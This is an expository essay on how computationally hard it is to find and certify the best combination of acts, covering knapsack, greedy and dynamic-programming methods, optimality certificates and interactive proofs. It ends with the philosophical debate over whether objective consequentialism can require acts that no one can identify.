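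Using stored rules also takes work. The agent has to recognise which situation it is in, and somebody has to have worked out the right act for that situation. Stenseke and Balkenius built a simulation that shows when this is worth doing. Their programs made 300 successive decisions across ten situations, and each possible act had a random value between −40 and 40 that could be found only by trying it. One program tried every act in a situation, then compared all the recorded values each time that situation came up again. Another tried every act and compared the values once, then stored the best act as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best acts, but the program with rules used only a twentieth of the resources. Both had to try every act first, so the rules saved only the repeated comparisons. They would save nothing for an agent choosing a complex act in a situation it will never face again.

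Reynolds's low ranking for hedonism raises a different possibility, that an agent could save effort by caring about fewer people. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault's *Bounded Morality* distinguishes breadth, the number of beings a finite agent counts as morally relevant, from depth, the amount of reasoning it needs to work out how they affect one another. In Stenseke's C2, greater breadth only multiplies the work, so counting the effects on a thousand people instead of one takes a thousand times as many questions. Adding ten elementary acts in C4 also multiplies the work by about a thousand, even for a hedonist, if the hedonist plans combinations of acts.

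### Additive values and a budget

A simple constraint can make the search hard even when acts don't interact. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and the values of acts add up. Act A costs 6 and is worth 66, while B and C cost 5 each and are worth 50 each. A is the best single act and also gives the most value per unit of cost, 11 against 10. But an agent that buys A has only 4 left, too little for B or C, so its total is 66. Buying B and C uses the whole budget and gives 100.

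Buying the acts with the highest ratios of value to cost first can give a much worse result than this. Suppose the budget is 1,000, one act costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 1,000 and is worth 1,000. The agent buys the first act and can no longer afford the second, so it gets a value of 2 instead of 1,000.

A small change prevents such failures. The agent selects acts in order of ratio until it reaches one that doesn't fit in the remaining budget. It then compares the acts it has selected with the best single act that fits in the full budget, and keeps whichever is worth more. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best selection. The selected acts and the one that didn't fit have the best available ratios and together exceed the budget, so their combined value is at least that of any selection within the budget. One of the two parts must therefore be worth at least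 half of the best selection. In the first example the method still gives 66, which is above the guaranteed 50.

Choosing the best selection within a budget is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard even though its values are additive. Because of additivity, the agent doesn't have to value every combination separately, but with a budget it may still have to search through them.

### Diminishing returns

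Some interactions are mild enough for a simple method to do well. A *greedy* method adds one act at a time, always the one that raises the total most given the acts already chosen. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the result is worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible, or about 63%, under these conditions:

- Doing nothing is worth 0, and adding an act never lowers the total.
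- Returns diminish, so an act never adds more to a larger set of acts than it would to a smaller set within it.
- The only constraint is a limit k on how many acts the agent may choose.
- The agent can determine exactly how much each act would add.

To prove this, let B be the value of the best set of k acts, and suppose the agent has already chosen a set S. If it added all the acts in the best set, it would have at least B, because adding acts never lowers the total, so it would gain at least B − v(S). Since returns diminish, the gains from adding those k acts separately to S total at least as much, so at least one of them would add (B − v(S))/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least that much. Each step therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between v(S) and B. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × B, which is less than B/e.

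For example, a health service can open two clinics to serve twelve villages. A northern site would reach the six northern villages, a southern site the six southern ones, and a central site three northern and four southern ones. The greedy method opens the central clinic first because it reaches the most villages. The northern site would then add three villages and the southern site two, so the method opens the northern clinic and reaches ten villages in total, while the northern and southern clinics together would have reached all twelve. With k = 2, the greedy method is guaranteed at least 75% of the best possible value, which is nine villages here. In the same year, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best value for all value functions of this kind unless its number of queries grows faster than any fixed power of n.

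Acts that support one another can violate the condition of diminishing returns. The village clinic's refrigerator and vaccine are an example, and a greedy agent that stops when no single addition improves the total buys neither. But the greedy method sometimes finds the best combination even when the condition fails and its guarantee doesn't apply. In the relief agency's table, the agent chooses food first because food alone is worth 4, more than medicine or the repair alone. Adding the repair raises the total to 10, and then adding medicine raises it to 17, the best possible. The agent would then carry out the repair first, even though it chose food first.

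The agent can't establish from a few queries that returns diminish everywhere, because the condition might fail for a combination it hasn't examined. It needs a reason drawn from how the acts work. For the health service, the reason is that a village that one clinic already reaches can't gain access again from a second clinic.

### Dynamic programming

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed *dynamic programming* in the 1950s for decisions made in steps. Suppose an agent has ten choices at each of twenty steps. There are 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to examine them all. But many sequences may lead to the same situation, and from there they have the same possible futures, so the agent has to solve each situation only once.

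It works backwards. Let W(t, s) be the most value that the agent can still obtain if it is in state s at step t. Then

W(t, s) = the highest value, over all acts a, of r(s, a) + W(t + 1, s′),

where r(s, a) is the value that act a produces straight away and s′ is the state to which it leads. The agent starts with the last step, where nothing follows, and stores the best act for every state. It then moves back one step and uses the stored results. With 1,000 possible states, it evaluates ten acts in each of 1,000 states at each of twenty steps. That makes 200,000 evaluations, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

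The village clinic example needs only two states, with a refrigerator and without one. On the second day, ordering the vaccine is worth 45 with a refrigerator and −3 without one, so the most the clinic can obtain that day is 45 in the first state and 0 in the second, where it should order nothing. On the first day, buying the refrigerator is worth −5 + 45 = 40, while not buying it is worth 0. Buying is better, although it is worth −5 by itself, because its total value includes the value of the order it makes possible.

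The calculation also assumes that the agent will choose the best act at every later step. For steps it can't control now, the agent should use the value of what it will probably do instead of the highest value.

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent replaces W(t + 1, s′) with its probability-weighted average over the possible next states, and the calculation produces a policy. If each act could lead to any of the 1,000 states, the 200,000 evaluations involve 200 million multiplications, which is still easy for a computer.

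### What the state has to contain

The method gives the right answer only if the state includes everything about the past that affects which acts are available, what they would lead to and how much value they would add. If medicine helps less where food has already arrived, the state has to record which villages have food. If the agent cares about a fair distribution, the state has to record how much each village has received, even if this makes no difference to the trucks and roads. A promise made at the third step belongs in the state for as long as the agent could still break it.

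For the foundation with 60 applicants, the state can be the amount spent so far. If all sums are in whole thousands, there are 1,001 possible amounts from zero to $1 million. The foundation can consider the applicants one at a time and note which amounts it can reach, which takes about 60,000 steps instead of 2⁶⁰. This doesn't contradict the proof that subset sum is NP-complete. If the sums had twenty digits each and no common unit larger than a cent, the list of sums would still fit on a page, but there could be far too many possible totals to go through.

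Every additional yes-or-no fact in the state can double the number of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, while thirty give more than a billion. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. It explains why his method, dynamic programming, doesn't contradict Bylander's result. Dynamic programming takes little time relative to the number of states, but a short description of a problem can define an enormous number of them. The puzzle with 30 switches, for example, has 2³⁰ states, one for each combination of switches that could be on.

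If the agent can't observe the state, it has to base its choices on what it has observed so far, or on the probability it now assigns to each possible state. With 1,000 possible states, those probabilities form a list of 1,000 numbers, which the agent uses in place of a single known state. The number of different lists that can arise may grow with every observation, which is one reason partial observation makes planning so hard.

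### What worst-case proofs leave open

If a problem is NP-hard, no method solves every case of it quickly unless P equals NP. This doesn't mean that most cases are hard, or that the ones an agent meets are. The foundation's problem is easy when all the sums are in round thousands, as grants often are. Small problems are easy too. Stenseke points out that five ingredients give only 32 combinations, counting the empty bowl.

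The definition of "quickly" is also only a rough guide. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as quick but needs about 10³⁰ steps when n = 2, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps counts as slow but needs only about a million when n = 20. Sometimes the exponential growth comes entirely from one feature of the problem, such as the number of acts that interact, and the method stays fast even on large problems if that feature is small.

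NP-hard problems can also differ greatly in how close a fast method can get to the best value. For the knapsack problem, known methods guarantee 99% of the best value and stay fast as the number of acts grows. For others, such as the babysitter problem, no fast method can guarantee even a tiny share of it unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved quickly. Stenseke focuses on exact solutions partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how much loss is acceptable.

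From these and similar results, Stenseke firmly concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if a perfect machine must find the best act in every possible case within a practical amount of time. A machine may still succeed in the cases it actually meets, since those may be small or have a structure that it can use. But an agent can't assume that its cases are like this. Stenseke cites work by Jürg Nievergelt and colleagues to argue that many real problems have no identifiable structure for a method to exploit. The most direct way to find out whether a hospital's or a charity's choices are among these problems is to run the method on those choices and measure how long it takes.

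## How hard it is to check that a chosen complex act is the best

An agent can find the best complex act without knowing that it is the best. In the budget example, an agent with 10 to spend might buy acts B and C on a lucky guess. One addition confirms that the pair is worth 100, but it doesn't rule out some other purchase worth 105.

### Evaluating, comparing and ruling out

*Evaluation* means working out what one complex act is worth, *comparison* means working out which of two is worth more, and *verification* here means establishing that no available act is worth more than the chosen one. If an agent has 60 elementary acts with additive values, evaluating a selection of them takes at most 59 additions, and comparing two selections takes about twice as many. To verify that a selection is the best, the agent has to rule out up to 2⁶⁰ others.

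People often evaluate an act, or compare it with a few alternatives, and present the result as verification that the act is the best. Suppose a charity aims to save 350 lives, finds a set of grants that would save 400, and correctly confirms that this set would save more lives than the three others its staff proposed. A set that nobody proposed could still save 500.

Another common test is to change one act at a time and check that no change improves the total. The village clinic's choice to buy nothing passes this test because neither the refrigerator nor the vaccine improves the total alone, even though buying both would be far better.

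### Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs

*coNP* contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof, whereas NP requires such a proof for every "yes". "Is this purchase the best one within the budget?" belongs to coNP, because a better purchase within the budget proves that the answer is "no". If the answer is "yes", no single purchase proves it.

The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz showed in the 1970s that checking whether a given tour is the shortest is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in coNP.

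To see why, suppose a road joins each pair of 20 towns, and each road is either good, taking one hour, or bad, taking two. A driver has a tour, a round trip that visits every town once, with 19 good roads and one bad one, so it takes 21 hours. A better tour would have to take 20 hours and use only good roads, so hers is the shortest exactly when no such tour exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even given a tour with only one bad road. A quick general method for checking whether a tour is the shortest would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly.

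If every shortest tour had a short, quickly checkable proof that it was the shortest, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe they differ, though nobody has proved it. Some problems have short proofs for both yes and no answers, such as whether a given way of pairing people off makes as many pairs as possible.

### Checking a plan against moral principles

Lindner and colleagues judge a plan's outcome by u(sₖ), the value of its final state. Their utilitarian principle permits the plan if and only if

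u(sₖ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could have reached.

Each action also has a value of its own, which need not depend on its effects. The deontological principle permits a plan if and only if no action in it has a negative value. An agent can therefore check a plan by examining its actions one at a time, without considering any other plan.

They test these and other principles on two well-known dilemmas. In one, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. Each survivor in the final state counts as 1 and each death as −1, so intervening is worth 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases and doing nothing is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Pushing the man also counts as bad in itself.

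| Principle | Condition for permitting a plan | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action is bad in itself | Yes | No | Proportional to the plan's length |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of the actions would not avoid any harm that remains at the end | No | No | coNP-complete |
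| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any harm that remains at the end | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | No harm that remains at the end is a means to the goal | Yes | No | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | No bad action or instrumental harm, a goal with something good and nothing bad in it, and a final value above 0 | Yes | No | coNP-complete |

The Asimovian principle is named after the writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm people or to let harm happen through inaction. In both dilemmas the principle rules out every option, because somebody dies whatever the bystander does and each death was avoidable.

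The proof for the utilitarian principle turns an arbitrary planning problem into a question about a one-step plan. It assigns a value of 0 to the problem's own facts and actions, then adds two acts that each create a separate fact worth 1. The agent can always do the first act, but can do the second only after solving the problem. The plan of doing the first act and stopping is worth 1. This plan is permissible exactly when the problem has no solution, because an agent that could solve it could reach a state worth 2. Checking whether the plan is permissible therefore settles whether the problem has a solution, and that question is PSPACE-complete in general.

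The check is also in PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can search for a better state and then for a plan that reaches it. The apparent asymmetry between NP and coNP doesn't arise in PSPACE, because a program that answers yes or no within a memory limit can be changed to give the opposite answer within the same limit.

The do-no-harm principle requires a smaller search, because it considers only what would happen if the agent skipped some of the plan's own actions. One shortened plan that avoids the harm is enough to show that the original is impermissible, so checking that a plan is permissible is in coNP. But the checker may have to consider skipping several actions together. If two actions would each kill the same person, skipping only one doesn't save him. A plan with 20 actions has about a million shortened versions.

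The double-effect principle also contains a much easier test of value. It requires the final state to contain more good than bad, which takes one sum to check, rather than to be at least as good as every other reachable state. The principle is hard to check because of its condition on instrumental harm.

These results concern the hardest cases, and the trolley dilemmas themselves are trivial to check because each has only two final states.

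### When other agents' acts are unknown

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, studied an agent whose values are ranked instead of summed. Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move, which delays the delivery, or sound an air horn, which annoys them. Its values, in order of importance, are never to do anything dangerous, never to annoy anyone, and to deliver promptly. The robot compares the two plans by the highest-ranked value on which they differ. It should ask, because asking annoys nobody. If the hospital ranks prompt delivery above not annoying people for an urgent operation, the robot should use the horn, except near an operating theatre, where the noise is dangerous.

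Comparing two such plans is quick, but determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This difference in difficulty doesn't depend on measuring value with a single number, because it remains even though the agent never has to add anything up.

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) considers settings with several agents. If a central planner decides what everyone does, the results for a single agent still hold. An agent that knows only its own plan cannot tell what will result from it, because that also depends on what the others do. It could judge each plan by its best or worst possible result. Comparing even two plans in either way is PSPACE-complete, because the agent has to search through what everyone else might do to evaluate each one. Determining whether the agent could be to blame for violating a given value is also PSPACE-complete.

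Even after all this checking, the plans may tie. One of their examples is a childcare robot that holds some toys and plays with two children. One child could block all the robot's moves while the other rearranges the toys as badly as possible. Every plan the robot has then leads to the same worst case, so comparing worst cases can't show which plan is best.

A version with two toys and full cooperation is much easier to check. The values, in order, are that each child ends up with a toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children end up with equal numbers. If the robot gives each child one toy, it satisfies all three values, so no plan could do better and nobody has to examine the others. More generally, an agent can prove that an act is the best by finding a limit that no act can exceed and showing that its act reaches it.

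### A certificate for the budget example

The agent in the budget example needs such a limit for B and C, which each cost 5 and are worth 50. The other act, A, costs 6 and is worth 66.

Suppose the agent could also buy any fraction of an act for the same fraction of its cost and value. It would do best to buy A, which gives the most value per unit of cost, and then spend the remaining 4 on four fifths of B, for a total value of 66 + 40 = 106. Since the agent could still choose to buy only whole acts, no purchase of whole acts can be worth more than 106.

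A checker can confirm this limit without redoing the calculation. At a price of 10 per unit of cost, B and C are each worth exactly their price of 50, and A is worth 6 more than its price of 60. Any purchase within the budget has a total price of at most 100, so it is worth at most 100 + 6 = 106.

The agent still has to deal with the gap between 100 and 106, which it can do by splitting the purchases into two cases:

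- With A, only 4 remains, and neither B nor C fits. The purchase is worth at most 66.
- Without A, the most the agent can buy is B and C. The purchase is worth at most 100.

Every purchase belongs to one of these cases, so none is worth more than 100. This record is an *optimality certificate*, which lets a checker confirm, without repeating the whole search, that no option is better. The method of splitting into cases and bounding each one is called *branch and bound*. It saves little work with three acts, but with 60, a bound that eliminates a case after the agent has decided about only ten acts rules out 2⁵⁰ selections at once.

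Some certificates of this kind are very long. Suppose an agent has a budget of 31 and can choose among 31 acts that each cost 2 and are worth 2. It can afford 15 of them, worth 30, but if it could take fractions of acts, it could reach 31. If it splits the problem into cases by including or excluding one act at a time, the fractional limit stays at 31 until a case includes at least 16 acts or excludes at least 16. The certificate therefore needs at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. Robert Jeroslow published examples of this type in 1974.

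Yet 16 acts would total 32, so at most 15 fit. A checker that accepts this kind of rounding needs only a one-line certificate. The length of a certificate therefore depends on the rules of reasoning the checker accepts as well as on the problem.

### Why arbitrary values allow no shortcut

These limits all depend on knowing that the values are additive. Suppose instead that v is arbitrary and a checker can learn about it only by querying it. A helper gives the checker a combination S, along with any record the helper chooses, and claims that S is the best.

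As in the search for the best act, any unexamined combination might be worth more than S. The helper's record can't rule this out, because the helper could have written the same record whether or not a better combination exists. So the checker must examine every combination or trust the helper about the rest. If exactly one combination is better than S and the checker examines a random half of them, it has a 50% chance of missing the better one.

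Verification is harder than search in that luck can't always shorten it. An agent trying to open a safe with 30 switches may find the right setting on its first attempt, and it then knows that it has succeeded, because no setting is worth more than 1. But if the safe is broken and no setting opens it, the agent can prove this by trial only if it tries all 1,073,741,824 settings.

### Certificates that a computer can check

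A *certifying algorithm* produces a certificate along with its answer so that a separate, usually simpler program can check the answer. For one family of solvers, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of answer: a solution, which can be checked by inspection, and two that cannot, a report that there is no solution and a claim that a solution is optimal.

Unchecked claims of optimality are sometimes wrong. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) concerns problems in which a program must choose the set of items with the lowest total weight that includes at least one item from each of several lists. Certificates showed that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly claimed optimality nine times, on four problem instances. Another solver, Exact SCIP, gave four wrong results. Recording the certificates usually added little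 to the running time, with a median increase of 10.7%. Checking them took much longer, with a median of almost six times the solving time, and the checker finished 712 within its ten-hour limit.

Checking that a planning program's plan works is easy, because a checker can simulate it step by step. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) presents two ways to certify that a plan also has the lowest possible total cost. One is to rewrite the task so that the total cost must stay slightly below the plan's, and then prove that the rewritten task has no solution. This can be far harder than finding the plan. Suppose an agent has to turn on 20 lights, each with its own switch. The search method in the paper's example finds the best plan after examining 20 states. After the rewriting, it would have to examine 1,048,555 states to show that 19 flips are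 not enough.

Their other method builds up lower limits on the cost of reaching the goal. Suppose an agent can leave a state in two ways. One costs 6 and leads to a state at least 2 away from the goal, and the other costs 4 and leads to a state at least 5 away. The original state is then at least 8 away, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. Repeating such steps gives a lower limit for the starting state. In Mugdan and colleagues' experiments, checking took extra computation but remained practical, and every certificate passed.

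Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, proposed a more general format. Its central part is an *invariant*, a statement about the agent's state and the cost so far that remains true whatever the agent does. The certificate has to prove three things:

- The invariant is true at the start, when the cost is 0.
- If it is true before an action, it is true afterwards.
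- In a state that meets the goal, it can be true only if the cost is at least B.

Together these imply that no plan costs less than B. For example, in the switch puzzle with two switches, the agent can flip the second only when the first is on, and it has to end with only the second on. The invariant is that the agent has made at least the number of flips in this table:

| First switch | Second switch | Flips so far, at least |
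|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| On | On | 2 |
| Off | On | 3 |

The invariant is true at the start. Each possible flip moves the agent one row up or down the table, so the required number of flips rises by at most one while the actual number rises by exactly one. The invariant therefore stays true, so reaching the goal takes at least three flips. For 30 switches, a full table would have over a billion rows, but a short formula can give each row's number. This means a proof that a plan is the shortest can be much shorter than the plan.

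Not every planning task has such a neat invariant. Dold and colleagues prove that checking a certificate is quick relative to the length of the task and the certificate. The certificate may be enormous, so this is consistent with the result that checking plans is PSPACE-complete. They also argue that A*, a standard search method for planning, can record such a certificate while it runs and take only a constant number of times longer, provided it can justify its estimates of the remaining cost with equally little overhead. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, has since added a formal proof that a valid certificate guarantees its limit.

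The same need arises in circuit design, where the elementary steps are logic gates and the best circuit is the one with the fewest. A working circuit with m gates shows that m gates are enough, but proving that m − 1 are too few requires a certificate. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, certified 121 such results for small circuits. A separate program checked proofs for 111 of them, and a simple counting argument settled the other ten. None of the earlier answers was found to be wrong, though the final run could only confirm them. A new search that ignored the earlier answers covered 84 of the 121, and its results matched every time. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes and the largest was 301 megabytes. Checking took 1.9 times as long as solving.

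Some larger circuits have no such proof, including those for one component of the AES encryption standard. Since 2001, researchers have reduced the smallest known circuit for this component from 108 gates to 88. Nobody knows whether 88 is close to the minimum, because the only known lower limit, according to Pandey, is 32 gates, which follows from simple counting.

### Questioning a powerful prover

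When no short certificate exists, a checker may still verify a claim by asking questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with little computing time can verify any true claim in PSPACE by exchanging messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. The checker doesn't have to trust the prover, because it chooses its questions at random and a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing. By this theorem, a powerful planner could convince a weak checker that a plan passes the utilitarian test, even if a written proof would be too long to read.

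Shamir built on a technique that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed shortly before. The relief agency example can show how it works. With its interaction terms, the agency's value function is

v = −2R + 3M + 4F + 8RM + 8RF − 2MF − 2RMF,

where R, M and F are each 1 if the agency repairs the road, sends medicine or sends food, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prover claims that the values of all eight combinations add up to 46.

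1. The checker asks for the total over the four combinations of M and F, as a formula in R. The prover answers 12 + 22R.
2. The checker sets R to 0 and to 1, gets 12 and 34, and confirms that they add up to 46.
3. It then picks a random number for R, say 5, although no one can repair a road five times. The formula gives 122, so the prover has to show that the four remaining values add up to 122 when R is 5.
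4. They do the same for M and then for F. If the checker picks 3 and 7, the prover's last formula should give 175.
5. The checker puts 5, 3 and 7 into the formula for v and gets 175 itself.

A prover that claimed a total of 50 would have to give a false formula in the first step, such as 14 + 22R. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of R. Unless the checker picks that value, the prover must then defend another false claim. By the last step, the checker's own calculation will almost certainly show that the prover's claim is false.

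This technique saves nothing with three elementary acts, but with 30 it takes 30 rounds instead of a sum of over a billion values. To prove that a complex act is the best, the prover would show that a formula counting the better complex acts totals 0. The checker must be able to calculate the formula at the end, so the technique doesn't help when v is arbitrary, because the formula for v may then have a billion terms.

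Shamir's theorem makes checking easier but not the search, because the prover still has to do the enormous computation. The checker ends up almost certain rather than certain, and a transcript of the exchange may not convince anyone else, since a dishonest prover and checker could have agreed on the questions beforehand.

### What a certificate takes for granted

A checker confirms that no option on a list is better than the chosen one, given the stated values and constraints, but it cannot detect an option missing from the list. If the agent with a budget of 10 could also buy an act D that costs 10 and is worth 120, the certificate for B and C would still pass because it doesn't include D.

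Mistakes can also enter when somebody translates the original problem into a form that a program can handle. Mugdan and colleagues point out that their method based on unsolvable tasks includes a step that rewrites the task, and that nothing checks this step, so a bug there would go unnoticed. In the format of Dold and colleagues, the checker confirms that the encoding matches the original planning task, but somebody wrote the description of that task, and it could contain mistakes. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies reformulations of optimisation problems, covers only the relation between the numerical models it receives. A separate check is needed to show that a model faithfully represents a description in ordinary language.

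Pandey made a mistake of this kind in the specification for a cipher called CLEFIA. A standard method produced a circuit with 134 gates, but the published figure for the same method was 121. The circuit matched the incorrect specification, so only the comparison with the published figure revealed the mistake. After the specification was corrected, the method produced a circuit with 121 gates.

A certificate can still show the agent which mistakes would matter. In the budget example, the case with A has a limit of 66, so the estimate of A's value would have to be too low by more than 34 before B and C stopped being the best choice. The agent should worry more about A's cost, because if A costs 5 instead of 6, the agent can buy A and B together and get a total value of 116.

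## Whether morality can require the best act when no one can identify it

Certifying that an act is the best requires a complete list of options and a known value for each. People deciding what to do rarely have either. If morality requires the best act, they may be obliged to do an act they can't identify.

### Moore on knowing one's duty

Moore thought no one can identify the best act. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he defined a duty as the act that produces more good than any possible alternative. To show that an act is a duty, we would have to know all the effects of that act and of every alternative, and how good those effects are. He thought our knowledge of causes is far too incomplete for that, so ethics can't provide a list of duties. But he thought it might still be possible to show which of the alternatives likely to occur to people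 would do the most good.

His claim combines two kinds of ignorance. An agent may not know what an act would lead to, and it may not know all the alternatives. Either can occur without the other, since a perfect forecaster could still overlook an option, and someone with only two options could still be unable to predict their results.

### Beating a chess master

Moore did not conclude that people have no duties. Howard-Snyder (1997) argued in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* that ignorance on this scale refutes *objective consequentialism*, the view that one ought to perform the act that would in fact have the best consequences. The argument relies on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do.

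A chess novice can't, in the ordinary sense of "can", beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, even though she can make any legal move and at least one series of legal moves would beat him. Howard-Snyder thinks we can't produce the best consequences for the same reason. Each act we would need is within our power, but we don't know which acts they are.

On this account of ability, a person can do something only if choosing to do it makes success likely. The tennis champion Pete Sampras can serve an ace against most players, although he sometimes misses. The novice has almost no chance of beating Karpov, even if she decides to. Howard-Snyder denies that a lucky win would prove she could beat him, and adds that if such luck did count, objective consequentialism would have about one chance in a billion of being true.

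Andrew Cortens objected that this reasoning proves too much. People sometimes don't know which moral theory is correct, so they don't know how to do what they ought to do. By the same reasoning, they would be unable to do it, and it would be false that they ought to do what they ought to do. Howard-Snyder replied that earnestly trying to act rightly almost always makes success more likely, and here required only that trying significantly increase the chance of success. This weaker test doesn't fit the chess case well, because a year of lessons might make the novice a hundred times more likely to beat Karpov and still leave her with almost no chance.

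### Typing a text that nobody has thought of

In *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, Eric Wiland (2005) drew a different conclusion from cases of this kind, arguing that if objective consequentialism is true, we almost never act rightly. Someone at a keyboard can type an article that explains how to cure AIDS, since she can press each of the required keys in turn. With 50 keys and 10,000 keystrokes, she can produce about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ different texts, and one of them would almost certainly do more good than anything she does today. Philosophy Now's *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences* adds that choosing the best series of acts is far less likely than choosing the best single act. If someone has one chance in ten of choosing the best act each time, independently, the chance of doing so twenty times in a row is one in 10²⁰.

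Howard-Snyder's argument works only if the novice is unable to win, while Wiland's works only if the typist is able to write the article. If consequentialists grant that the typist has this ability, they must accept that almost everything people do is wrong. If they deny it, they need a reason to exclude the article from the typist's options.

Portmore's test of present control supplies such a reason. Nothing the typist can decide now would lead her to type the article, unless somebody gives her the text to copy. But the test doesn't exclude short sequences. The philosopher Erik Carlson described a safe that opens when someone dials 448-961-5237. Anybody can decide now to dial that number and then do it. Someone who doesn't know the combination and has one attempt has ten billion options, all within her present control, and no idea which is best.

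### Whether the requirement is impossible

Carlson used the example of the safe to answer Howard-Snyder. He first argued that the person can open the safe, because she can dial the number and dialling it would open the safe. On this view, someone can do an act if there is some description under which she would succeed if she tried to do it, even if she has no reason to think of that description.

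This standard counts people as able to do too much. It implies that almost anyone with a keyboard could write the article about AIDS. Ordinary morality would surely require anyone who could write it to do so, yet nobody blames people for not writing it. Andrić (2016) rejects Carlson's first answer for this kind of reason.

Carlson's second answer is that the theory requires the particular act that would have the best consequences, here dialling 448-961-5237, and never an act of the type "producing the best consequences". The person can certainly dial that number. Howard-Snyder replied that the theory then becomes a huge list of unrelated duties, such as moving a pawn or taking two steps to the left. Andrić answers that a single formula explains every item, because each act on the list would have better consequences than its alternatives. The formula states what makes an act obligatory, and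 nobody has a further duty to follow it as an instruction.

This removes the conflict with "ought implies can", since every act on the list is one the agent can do. In a comment on Howard-Snyder's article, Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, also thinks that the restriction to performable acts is a more serious defence than Howard-Snyder allowed, though he argues that the principle still discredits the theory. But the restriction doesn't help the person at the safe. She is able to dial the number she ought to dial, but her chance of doing so is one in ten billion.

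### Choosing by expected value

Many consequentialists respond that morality requires the act with the highest expected value, not the one with the best actual outcome. An example from Frank Jackson shows why this is attractive. Dr. Jill knows that drug B would cure her patient with some side effects, an outcome worth 75. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely (100) and the other would kill him (−100), but she can't tell which is which. Giving nothing is worth −50. If A and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, so B has the highest. Dr. Jill should give B even though she knows it isn't the best act.

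Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this change doesn't make the theory any easier to use. To follow it, Dr. Jill would have to:

1. list all her alternatives;
2. list every possible outcome of the first one;
3. write down the value and the probability of each outcome;
4. multiply each value by its probability and add up the results;
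5. repeat this for every other alternative, then choose the one with the highest total.

Dr. Jill cannot complete even the first step. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs that doctors in the United States could prescribe. They form about 288 million pairs, not counting different doses or larger combinations. Each prescription also has at least thousands of possible outcomes, because Feldman counts every complete way the world might turn out as a separate outcome. Dr. Jill has no opinion about the value or probability of most of these outcomes, and her patient would die before she worked through them all.

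The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted that people lack precise methods and thought that imprecise ones would have to suffice. Elizabeth Harman suggested that someone might simply see which option has the highest expected value. Feldman doubts that people can intuit this, and replies to Smart that anyone aiming at the actual best could use imprecise methods too, so nothing has been gained.

That reply goes too far. If Dr. Jill guesses which drug is actually best, she will give A or C and may kill her patient. A rough comparison of expected values leads her to B. She also doesn't have to describe complete worlds. She can group outcomes as "cured" or "dead" if she can estimate an average value for each group. But grouping outcomes doesn't shorten the list of prescriptions. Feldman's argument therefore refutes the claim that she can identify the option with the highest expected value, but it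 doesn't rule out using expected value to compare the few options she has in mind.

Feldman also rejects the more modest idea that people are blameless exactly when they maximise expected value. A drunken doctor who gives up on his calculations and hands over the first pills in his drawer may happen to maximise it, but he still deserves blame. A careful doctor doesn't deserve blame if he fails to maximise it because his calculator malfunctions. Feldman thinks the way to avoid blame depends on the circumstances. Sometimes one should ask an expert, sometimes toss a coin, and only in unusual cases calculate expected value.

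### Distant effects

In 2000, James Lenman raised a separate difficulty that would remain even if every agent had only two options. As Hájek (2024) explains in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, a trivial act can slightly delay the conception of a child, so that a different child is born, with different descendants for the rest of history. Nobody knows whether those people will do more good than the ones who would otherwise have existed. Expected value helps if the unknown effects favour each act equally, since they then cancel out, but philosophers disagree about whether ignorance justifies assuming this.

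### A standard that is not a method

In 1971 Eugene Bales distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. If consequentialism is an account of what makes acts right, it can be true even though nobody can use it to make decisions. Similarly, some round trip through 1,000 towns is the shortest whether or not a driver can find it, and she may do well to choose her route by a simpler rule. Feldman thinks Bales satisfactorily answered the complaint that utilitarianism is impractical.

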